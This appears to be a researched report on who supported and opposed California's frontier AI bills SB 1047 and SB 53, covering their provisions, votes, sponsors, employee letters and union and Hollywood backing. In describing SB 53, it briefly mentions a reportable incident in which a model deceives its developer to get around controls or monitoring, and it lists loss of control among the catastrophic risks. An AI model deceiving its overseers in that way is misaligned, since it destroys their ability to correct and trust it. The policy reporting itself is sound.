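# Who supported and who opposed California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

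## The two bills and the public record of who took sides

SB 1047 and SB 53 are two California bills on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. A year later the legislature passed SB 53, a much narrower bill, and Newsom signed it. Actors' unions, Elon Musk and researchers who study how AI might cause mass deaths supported SB 1047. Venture capitalists, senior Democrats in Congress and several of the best-known academics in the field opposed it. The two sides did not divide by party or by whether they had a stake in the industry. Musk supported the bill even though he owns an AI company that it would probably have covered.

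Some of the confusion arises because the bills kept changing. Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), so two people arguing about the bill that summer could easily have been discussing different texts. This section therefore starts with the final versions.

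### What the final texts required

The final version of SB 1047 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing a disaster, and would have let the state sue those that failed to do so. As enacted, SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) mainly requires the largest developers to publish on their websites how they handle the risk of disaster, and to follow what they publish.

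Both bills pick out models by training computation, which means the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips carry out while the model trains. The line in both is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. This is a quantity, like kilometres driven, and there is no "per second" in it. A slip in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for SB 53's last committee hearing, turns SB 1047's total into a rate. SB 1047 does use a rate elsewhere, to define the big computing clusters whose operators would have had to check on their customers: 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would need a million seconds, between eleven and twelve days, to get through 10^26 operations. (Real clusters fall short of their theoretical maximum, so in practice it would take longer.)

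In June 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *SB 1047* (2024) that the bill's threshold was roughly ten times the computation used to train any existing model, so by that estimate the legislature was debating rules for models that had not yet been built.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Covered models: over 10^26 operations of training computation, costing over $100 million. Also fine-tuned versions of covered models, if the fine-tuning takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs over $10 million | Frontier models: over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, at any cost. The heavier duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
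| Harm in view | Critical harm: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a model under little human oversight; anything of similar gravity | Catastrophic risk: a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident involving weapons of these kinds, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or loss of control |
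| Safety duties | Cybersecurity and a written safety protocol before training; tests and safeguards before release; no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. All frontier developers publish a transparency report with each new model |
| Shutdown capability | Developers must be able to halt training and every copy of the model they control | No requirement |
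| Audits | A third-party audit every year from 2026 | No requirement; large developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Incident reporting | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical harm | Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents |
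| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then up to 30% for a repeat, if the violation does harm or poses an imminent threat; damages on top | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| Enforcing body | Attorney General, with a new Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations | Attorney General |
| CalCompute (a public computing cluster) | A plan by 2026, if the budget pays for it | A plan by 2027, if the budget pays for it |

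Three of these rows need more than a table cell.

SB 1047, the 2024 bill, would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer's own safety documents allowed it. SB 53 has no such ban and leaves the content of the safety framework largely to the company. The framework must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the internal use of models, but according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". A company with a lax framework can therefore comply by following it, as long as the company does not mislead anyone about the risk.

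The bills differ in which incidents developers must report, as well as in the deadline. If thieves copied the trained parameters of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would have had 72 hours under SB 1047 to tell the Attorney General, provided the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies to loss of control over a model. SB 53 does not require injury for one kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

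SB 53's whistleblower protections are also narrower than SB 1047's. SB 1047 would have protected workers, including contractors, who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law and the model fell below the bill's thresholds. SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job involves catastrophic risks, and they apply to reports of a "specific and substantial danger" from such a risk or of a violation of the act. Other employees keep their rights under ordinary California labour law.

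Some provisions are not in the table. SB 1047 would have made operators of large computing clusters collect the identity and business purpose of any customer buying enough computation to train a covered model. SB 53 dropped that requirement and added a ban on new city and county rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. CalCompute stayed almost unchanged, which is not surprising, since even the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed SB 1047, had praised that part of the bill.

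### What a violation could cost

SB 1047 would have tied its maximum fine to the cost of the computation used to train a model, at 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for any later one. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, regardless of training cost. For a model just above SB 1047's $100 million threshold, that bill's maximum fines would have been about $10 million and $30 million. For a model with $1 billion of training computation, they would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53's $1 million cap is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the law can fine.

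But the two fines cover different violations. SB 1047's percentages would have applied only where a violation killed or injured someone, damaged or stole property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that never published its safety protocol would have owed no such fine, although the Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction. Under SB 53, the same omission can cost a large developer up to $1 million even if no one is harmed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53's penalties as "much more lenient" than those of SB 1047. That is right when a model does serious damage, which is the case most people had in mind, but SB 53 is harsher on missing paperwork.

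SB 53 requires frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less to publish basic transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but its civil penalties apply only to large developers.

### Dates and votes

The vote totals below come from two bill trackers, FastDemocracy for SB 1047 and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) for SB 53. The date SB 53 took effect comes from *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), a note to clients from the law firm DLA Piper.

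| Date | Event | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
| 21 May 2024 | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 28 August 2024 | Assembly passes an amended version | 48–16 |
| 29 August 2024 | Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 9 September 2024 | The bill reaches Newsom | |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes it | |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 | |
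| 28 May 2025 | Senate passes it | 37–0 |
| 17 June 2025 | Newsom's working group on frontier models publishes its final report | |
| 12 September 2025 | Assembly passes an amended version | 59–7 |
| 13 September 2025 | Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments | 29–8 |
| 23 September 2025 | The bill reaches Newsom | |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs it | |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |

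Early news reports of the Assembly's vote on SB 1047 gave differing totals. The official history records the vote as 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting. Assembly members can add their votes after the roll call, which probably explains the discrepancy. LegiScan has a smaller discrepancy for SB 53, listing one July 2025 committee vote as both 10–0 and 9–0.

The votes are a poor guide to how hard people fought over the bills. SB 1047 passed its first four committees without a No vote, and the Senate with only one. Noes became more common in July and August 2024, when one Assembly committee voted 9–1 and the next 11–3. SB 53 followed a similar course a year later, with unanimous votes until the end of August and some Noes after that. Two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, voted for SB 1047 in the Assembly, so the final roll call did not split strictly along party lines.

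The positions of members who do not vote are harder to determine. A bill of this kind needs 41 Yes votes in the 80-seat Assembly regardless of how many members vote, so not voting has the same effect as a No but is not recorded as one. Some of the 15 may have been ill or out of the room, and others may have wanted to avoid offending either side. The tally does not record their reasons.

SB 1047 passed with nearly enough votes to override the veto. An override takes two thirds of each house, which is 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had won 30 votes in the Senate and 48 in the Assembly, six short of the threshold there. The legislature never overrode the veto.

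### Where positions become public

The main record of organisations' positions is the committee register. Before a California committee hears a bill, interested groups send in letters taking one of a few standard stances: support, support if amended, oppose unless amended, or oppose. Committee staff then write an analysis for the members that quotes some of the letters and ends by listing the groups and their stances, known as registered positions. Staff also mark the bill's sponsors, the outside organisations that proposed it and campaign for it.

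CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a page in the news organisation's legislative database, reproduces the list of supporters and opponents that the Senate Judiciary Committee compiled for its April 2024 hearing. It has 41 supporters, mostly AI safety groups and small technology companies, and nine opponents, all business associations. Most of the best-known names in the debate are missing, including actors' unions, members of Congress, and the companies most likely to train a covered model (OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic). The two venture capital firms on the list, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures, both supported the bill.

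Musk, the most famous supporter of SB 1047, is the clearest example of what a register can miss. His name is not in the April 2024 list or in the September 2025 list for SB 53. The Assembly committee's June 2024 analysis mentions him only as a signatory of a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems, which is not a position on SB 1047. He endorsed the bill in a post on X in late August 2024, after it had cleared its last committee.

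Even the lists of organisations need some care. The SB 53 register has 56 lines of support, but three of them ("Encode", "Encode Ai Corporation" and "Encode Justice") belong to one group. One opponent, the Los Angeles County Business Federation, is tagged "(UNREG)" without explanation. Staff warned that some advocates might not have updated their positions, because the latest amendments had gone into print only days before the hearing. The summary at the top of the same analysis names two outright opponents, while the register lists five. Summaries can also overstate support. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) opens by saying that the bill has the support of "labor organizations", but only one entry in its register is recognisably a union body, the state's district council of iron workers.

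Counting names is a weak way to measure support. The California Federation of Labor Unions and a company called Earningsstream LLC each get one line in the SB 53 register. A trade association also gets one line, so its members can stay silent, and outsiders cannot tell from the list which members pushed for the position and which merely tolerated it.

A registered position also applies only to the version of the bill under consideration at the time. The bill that groups took sides on in April 2024 would have required developers to certify their models' safety under penalty of perjury, answer to a new Frontier Model Division, and publish uniform price lists for access to their models. None of these provisions were in the text that reached Newsom after a last round of amendments in August. The changes may have softened some groups' opposition and weakened others' support, but the April register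 can't show whether they did.

The analyses are useful, but they aren't neutral either. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told its members that "SB 1047's requirements are not onerous" and that there were many misconceptions about the bill. The staff had just proposed substantial amendments, so they were partly defending their own work. Their account of what the bill did is more reliable than their judgment of its critics.

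Letters to the governor fill some of the gaps. Once both houses have passed a bill, supporters and opponents turn from lobbying committees to lobbying the governor. Newsom had SB 1047 for twenty days and SB 53 for six. Members of Congress and company executives, who may never have written to a committee in Sacramento, could write to him directly and express views that fit none of the four standard labels. However, no official list collects these letters. Most of the publicly known ones were released by their senders, so the record favours people who wanted an audience.

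Individuals, especially academics and investors, state their positions mainly in posts and op-eds, and they usually give reasons. These pieces can become outdated. An essay from June 2024 may attack a clause that Wiener deleted in August, and nothing requires the writer to update it. It can also be hard to tell whether an employee who posts about a bill is speaking for the employer. A company that makes its case only in private meetings with legislators or the governor's staff may not appear in any of these sources.

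## The sponsors, AI safety organisations and AI company employees

Three organisations sponsored SB 1047, publicly backing it from the start. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbies for rules to prevent AI disasters. Encode Justice organises young people around AI policy, and Economic Security California Action, an affiliate of a national progressive group, campaigns against concentrated economic power.

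### How they came to share a bill

Wiener published an outline of a possible AI safety bill in 2023, before he had sponsors, and looked for help with the details. He contacted the Center for AI Safety, a research charity run by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks. US tax law restricts lobbying by charities, so the Center set up the Action Fund, partly to handle inquiries like Wiener's. Wiener then asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor the bill. Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication critical of the bill, reconstructed this sequence from statements by Nathan Calvin, then the Action Fund's senior policy counsel.

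How the economic-justice part got into the bill is less clear. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources in the campaign, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that "someone made some kind of deal" to merge two wish lists. That evidence is thin, but the groups' own statements are consistent with it. Economic Security California Action's *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), a press release for the bill's introduction, is mostly about CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and treats safety testing as secondary. The Action Fund's June 2024 letter to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection instead began with threats to public safety and national security before mentioning help for academics and startups.

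Encode Justice made much the same safety case as the Action Fund, but also spoke for young people. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, said after the veto that young people should not "inherit a world bearing the costs of what gets broken along the way".

The alliance's members had to give up little to work together. The safety duties would have fallen on companies that could spend over $100 million training a model, while the cluster was for people without that much money. However, by the end of August legislators had removed the bill's rules on fair and transparent pricing, which Economic Security California Action had praised in its February release.

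### What CalCompute was for

Training a large model takes more computing power than most universities or startups can afford. Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project argued in CalMatters (2025) that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate computing infrastructure, which keeps smaller competitors out. Foster proposed a public option, like the Postal Service, that would compete with the private providers without replacing them.

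Wiener had a different reason to like CalCompute: it helped him answer opponents who accused him of stifling the AI industry. In his statement to the Assembly committee, he promised that it would "promote the growth of the AI industry". Safety researchers stood to gain too, since the June 2024 text made the safe deployment of large models the first subject for the project's consultants to study.

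Projects with these purposes, such as building a medical product or testing a model for dangerous abilities, would compete for the same computing time. CalCompute was easier to agree on because the bill left planners to propose a process for choosing projects and left funding to future budgets.

CalCompute also returned in a bill sooner after the veto than the safety rules did. In January 2025, Foster urged lawmakers not to let it "die on the vine". The early version of the new bill in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) contained CalCompute and whistleblower protections, but not the transparency duties the law is now known for. CalCompute, the part that mattered most to the economic-justice group, was therefore half the bill for several months in 2025.

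### The employees' letters

On 9 September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision, current and former employees of the leading AI companies published a statement urging him to sign it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports around 120 signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, while Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports 113. The signatories included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic; Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI; Rob Keele, head of legal at Musk's company xAI; and Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google.

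The signatories of the statement believed that the most powerful models might soon help people to make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place. Opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had called the bill's demands impractical. The signatories disagreed, and they had special knowledge of what was feasible because they built these systems for a living. They had no particular expertise on the other objections, such as the effect on startups.

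Tech.co, citing the *San Francisco Standard*, reported that 37 of the signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill, 19 of them at Google DeepMind. These 37 probably took the most personal risk by signing. The others had left the large companies that opposed the bill or worked for firms that did not oppose it. The 120 signatories were a small, self-selected share of these companies' staff, so the letter doesn't show what a typical employee thought. In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Wiener's office cited polling that found tech workers more favourable to the bill than the general public, though most tech workers have never trained a frontier model.

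The employees also had a personal stake in SB 1047, which would have protected them if they reported dangers. A group of AI company employees had already asked for such protection in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in which they argued that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The Assembly committee's staff opened their analysis of the bill with a passage from the letter.

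On 21 August 2024, OpenAI came out against SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener. It cited the worry of Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California. The next day, two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders of the technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo of the policy staff, replied in support of the bill in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the state legislature. They wrote that they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe and resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop them responsibly.

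They answered the threat that companies would leave by saying that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever the company was based. This is a persuasive answer to the first half of Lofgren's worry, because a company could not have escaped the bill by moving its headquarters to Texas. It could still have escaped by withholding its models from Californians, but it would have given up the largest state economy in the country. Saunders and Kokotajlo added that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not carried it out.

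OpenAI also preferred federal action. The two replied that the existing federal proposals did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a dangerous product, and that Congress could always override California later. They also argued that AI companies had already promised to do most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a 2024 summit in Seoul. If so, the bill would have added little burden and changed little at companies that kept their promises, but it would have made those promises enforceable.

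They gave reasons to doubt OpenAI's promises. The company had threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity worth millions of dollars unless they signed away their right to criticise it, and had released GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures. These episodes support the case for whistleblower protection quite directly, but they are weaker evidence for rules on catastrophic harm. The pair partly acknowledged this, saying that nothing catastrophic had followed and attributing that to the limits of the technology so far. OpenAI told TechCrunch that the pair had misrepresented its position.

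In August 2024, Saunders and Kokotajlo praised Anthropic for engaging with the bill but objected to some of the changes it had obtained. So some of the bill's most committed supporters already thought Wiener had conceded too much.

Two years later, the employees and their bosses disagreed less. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Signing the statement probably took less courage than signing the 2024 letter, because it did not back a particular law that the signatory's employer was trying to stop.

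### The effective-altruism charge

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Some of its members and largest donors prioritise preventing human extinction, including from AI. Opponents of SB 1047 said the bill was this movement's project. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporters with ties to the movement by posting "EA just doing EA things", according to *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024).

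The charge fits the Center for AI Safety best. By Pirate Wires' count, the Center had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the foundation most closely associated with effective altruism. Encode's funding is more mixed. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reports that Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that its main funder was the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder. Encode now also lists conventional charitable foundations, as well as the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both give money to reduce extinction risk. It takes no corporate funding. The list is recent, so it does not establish who paid for the 2024 campaign. Economic Security California Action has no evident connection to the movement. Alexander, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, joked that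 the group "isn't part of our conspiracy".

The list of registered supporters from June 2024 shows a similar pattern. Roughly a third of its 39 entries are AI safety organisations, several of them student groups or small research institutes. The list also includes a large service workers' union and the Latino Community Foundation, neither of which is an effective altruist organisation.

The sponsors mostly replied by pointing to the bill's content and the breadth of its support. Hendrycks told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would have opposed it "irrespective of its content" and described its purpose as national security. In their joint statement on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors claimed the support of 77% of California voters. Alexander reported a better figure, 62% in favour and 25% against, from a poll whose wording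 supporters and opponents had agreed on.

People worried about extinction did much to start and shape the bill, and neither reply really disputes this. But they hardly hid their motive. The Assembly committee's analysis twice quotes "potentially resulting in human extinction", so legislators who read the first two pages knew what some of the bill's supporters feared. The bill's origin is also poor evidence about whether companies should test their models for dangerous abilities.

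The charge resurfaced in October 2025, after SB 53 became law. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately suggested that some safety advocates were serving their own interests or those of billionaires behind the scenes. In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025), advocates said the industry was trying to intimidate its critics. OpenAI had already subpoenaed Encode, which made their complaint somewhat more credible.

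### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

On 16 July 2024 Gray Swan, which Hendrycks co-founded and which sells tools for testing and securing AI models, announced its public launch. Three days later Pirate Wires argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market that his lobbying was helping to create, since SB 1047 would make developers test their models and hire outside auditors.

Hendrycks answered that the bill's auditors, like accountants, would check whether a company had done what it said, without judging the quality of its tests. Gray Swan did not intend to offer such audits. Pirate Wires replied that auditors would still need test results, and that developers might buy Gray Swan's tools to produce them. On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that it took no position on the bill, would not become an auditing company, and had designed none of its products around the bill's audit requirements. Hendrycks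 gave up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stayed on as an unpaid adviser.

The charge is partly right. Hendrycks testified for the bill on 2 July, two weeks before Gray Swan's launch, when the public had little chance of knowing about his interest in the company. The argument about audits is weaker, because the bill's accreditation scheme for auditors was optional before the June hearing, and it was the Assembly committee that proposed making audits compulsory from 2028. Pirate Wires had a stronger point about testing, which the bill required from the start.

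People also disagreed about who wrote the bill. Pirate Wires said the Action Fund had written it "in all but name", while Calvin said the fund gave technical advice and Wiener and his staff "made the final call". Both accounts can be true, because sponsors in California routinely propose language and the legislator is responsible for it.

Hendrycks' other jobs do not suggest that he was motivated by money. He advised xAI for $1 a year and took no equity. When he became an adviser to the data company Scale AI in November 2024, he told Goldman (2024), for *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, that the post paid "$12 a year". His admirers have sometimes overstated what he gave up. Alexander first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in equity because of the controversy, then added a correction saying that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less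 and that the $20 million was xAI equity that Hendrycks says he turned down.

### A new sponsor and a weaker bill

Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode (which had dropped "Justice" from its name) and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53. A new group, the Secure AI Project, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor.

The Action Fund does not seem to have given a public reason for not sponsoring SB 53. The most likely explanation is that the people who had worked on SB 1047 had moved to other organisations. Nick Beckstead, who had been policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, founded the Secure AI Project by early 2025. Calvin had led the Action Fund's work on SB 1047 before he went to Encode, according to Encode's *Nathan Calvin*. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard describes him as "a central figure" behind SB 53. The change of sponsor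 was therefore smaller than it looks. It also did little to weaken the effective-altruism charge, because Beckstead had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy and run the Future Fund, another large funder in the movement. The Action Fund may also have wanted to concentrate on Washington, or to spare the new bill another round of arguments about Hendrycks, but this is guesswork.

Safety advocates had begun arguing about a weaker bill as soon as Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, suggested splitting it up and pursuing one piece at a time, such as whistleblower protections or transparency requirements. He warned the safety movement against allying with unions and others who simply disliked AI. Alexander was unconvinced. He wrote that SB 1047 was already a compromise, since supporters had watered it down, and that the large companies had ignored the concessions.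 He questioned whether a slightly weaker bill would win over any group of opponents.

SB 53 was close to what Ball had proposed, and Newsom signed it, which counts in Ball's favour. However, two of the trade groups that had fought SB 1047, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, still opposed the new bill in July 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Alexander was right that concessions would not satisfy some opponents, but the governor's decision mattered more than their opposition.

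The sponsors presented the result as a success. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, called SB 53 "a breakthrough" and spoke of "creating CalCompute", although the law only orders a plan for it. The group also argued that the law would turn companies' voluntary promises into duties, on the principle of "trust, but verify". The Center for AI Safety was less enthusiastic, and its newsletter article *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called the bill the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047.

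Those who found SB 53 too weak had a serious argument, because it lets companies set most of their own standards and later rewrite their frameworks if they publish the new version with a justification. If competition pushes companies to cut corners, as many safety advocates expect, the public will get a record of it, but no outsider has to check that record, and in most cases the public has no power to stop the companies.

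Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued against adopting the bill nationally, quoting the report of Newsom's working group: "Transparency alone is insufficient". This is different from opposing SB 53 in California. A modest state law can be a good first step if legislators remain free to add to it, but if Congress copied that law and barred states from going further, stronger rules might never follow.

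The case for accepting SB 53 is that, after the veto of SB 1047, holding out for mandatory safety duties would probably have left California with no frontier safety law in 2025. Disclosure might also supply the evidence for stricter rules later. That depends on future politics, and people who think the dangers are only a few years away have reason to dislike the wait. Wiener himself later sought measures that SB 53 does not require. In September 2026, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, he and legislators from New York and Illinois asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing development and let third parties verify it.

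## Unions, Hollywood and civil society groups

When SB 1047 reached Newsom in September 2024, its supporters included large unions, film stars and feminist organisations. Few had worked on catastrophic risks from AI before, and some were also pressing for other AI laws that mattered more directly to their members.

### Who joined in 2024

SEIU California, the state council of a service workers' union with nearly two million members, was an early supporter of SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed it and the Latino Community Foundation as supporters for its June hearing, but the committee's analysis doesn't quote either group or explain their reasons. The state's iron workers had registered their support in April. They are missing from the June list, but the bill's sponsors named them as supporters on the day of the veto, and there is no sign that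 they had withdrawn their support in between.

Other well-known groups were not on the June register and wrote to Newsom instead. Three of their letters appeared on 11 September in The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024). One was from SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 screen actors, announcers and other performers. The union described the bill's requirement that developers test for and guard against disasters, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure or the development of biological weapons. It also cited its members' experience of AI, including nonconsensual deepfake pornography and the theft of their likenesses. It called SB 1047 "a measured first step" towards protecting its members and the public.

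The National Organization for Women (NOW), which has around 500,000 members, argued that the dangers AI experts warned of "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". People could make this argument about most disasters. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, also reminded Newsom that his record on reproductive rights and equal pay was one reason women kept voting for him. Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women in California, warned of a "race to develop the first independent thinking AI", after which it would be too late for safety rules. Both groups compared AI with social media. Fund Her's president, Valerie McGinty, told The Verge that social media had harmed children in ways that were hard to reverse, and that SB 1047 was a chance not to be "stuck playing catch up again".

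By the day of the veto, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action had also claimed the support of the United Food and Commercial Workers, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the advocacy group Parents Together. A sponsor's list of supporters is weaker evidence than a signed letter, but the labour federation and a group called Parents Together Action both registered support for SB 53 a year later, which makes the claim easier to believe.

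The best-known endorsement came on 24 September, when more than 125 actors, directors, producers and musicians published an open letter to Newsom. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) also lists Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay, Pedro Pascal and Mark Ruffalo among the signatories. They wrote that serious dangers from AI were no longer science fiction. By the end of the month, the sponsors counted over 180 artists. The signatories wrote as individuals, but they included SAG-AFTRA's president, Fran Drescher, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, and twelve members of its national board, so the letter was close to an official statement by the union's leadership.

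### The two digital-replica laws

A week before the artists published their letter, Newsom signed two bills that performers badly wanted. Both concern digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a real person's voice or appearance.

AB 2602 requires living performers' informed consent before anyone uses a digital replica of them. A studio cannot enforce a contract clause that lets it use a replica in place of a performer's own work if the clause is vague about the intended uses and the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. The bill aims to stop performers from signing away their likeness without realizing it. The state Senate passed it 37–1, and Crabtree-Ireland called it "one of our top legislative priorities" in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024).

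AB 1836 requires anyone who wants to use a replica of a deceased performer in a film, video game, audiobook or similar work to first get the consent of the performer's estate. SAG-AFTRA described the two bills as part of a "mosaic of protections in law and contract". The contract protections came from the 2023 actors' strike, which ended with a requirement that studios get performers' informed consent for replicas and pay them.

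Newsom signed both bills at the union's Los Angeles headquarters, with Drescher beside him. Inquirer's *Gov. Newsom signs bills to protect Hollywood actors from AI* (2024) dates the signing to Tuesday 17 September, but Jodi Long, president of the union's Los Angeles local, puts it a day earlier in *A Message From Los Angeles Local President Jodi Long*. Long also says the union sponsored both bills. Drescher said the new laws expanded "the AI protections we fought so hard for last year" (Fortune, 2024).

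Neither law concerns frontier models or mass casualties. A studio could violate both with a small model that SB 1047 would not have covered.

### Why actors backed a bill about mass deaths

Actors were paying attention to AI because they feared it would copy them and take their work, which may help explain their support for the bill. AI was perhaps the biggest obstacle to settling their 118-day strike. In The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, Jason George, a *Grey's Anatomy* actor and member of the union's negotiating team, called performers "the canaries in the coal mine".

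SB 1047 would have done nothing about digital replicas, and Newsom had already signed two bills addressing them a week before the artists published their letter. The signatories thanked him for those laws and then wrote that SB 1047 was not about protecting artists but "about protecting everyone". People usually say that their cause is good for everyone, so the phrase alone proves little. The timing is better evidence that the signatories cared about more than their likenesses, since they kept campaigning after the replica bills were signed.

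The union's own letter is harder to interpret, because SAG-AFTRA sent it while the replica bills were still awaiting a decision. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, thought it made the union sound worried about copied voices and stolen jobs, and willing to support "basically any anti-AI legislation" however distant from those concerns. This fairly describes the examples the union chose, but it leaves out the letter's passage on cyberattacks and biological weapons. It is also hard to reconcile with the union's record. SAG-AFTRA was tracking 18 other AI bills in 2024, mostly on replicas, deepfakes and copyright, and The Verge reported that SB 1047 was the first AI bill outside the entertainment industry that it had backed. California passed more than 40 AI bills that year, on subjects as remote from acting as self-driving trucks, so a union willing to support anything hostile to AI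 could have backed many others.

Alexander was less sceptical about the artists' letter, which he thought showed a more specific interest in existential risk. He also pointed to individuals who had taken the subject seriously for some time. Joseph Gordon-Levitt is a long-time effective altruist whose wife, a former OpenAI board member, voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Adam McKay directed *Don't Look Up*, a film about people who ignore an approaching comet, which AI safety advocates had praised as a metaphor for their situation.

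Most of the other signatories had no such history and had to rely on experts. Their letter cited the statement by AI company employees that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks. George compared Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn about AI, to Robert Oppenheimer. It is reasonable for non-experts to defer to insiders, but the letter therefore adds no independent evidence about the risk. It shows only that the insiders' warnings had spread well beyond the field.

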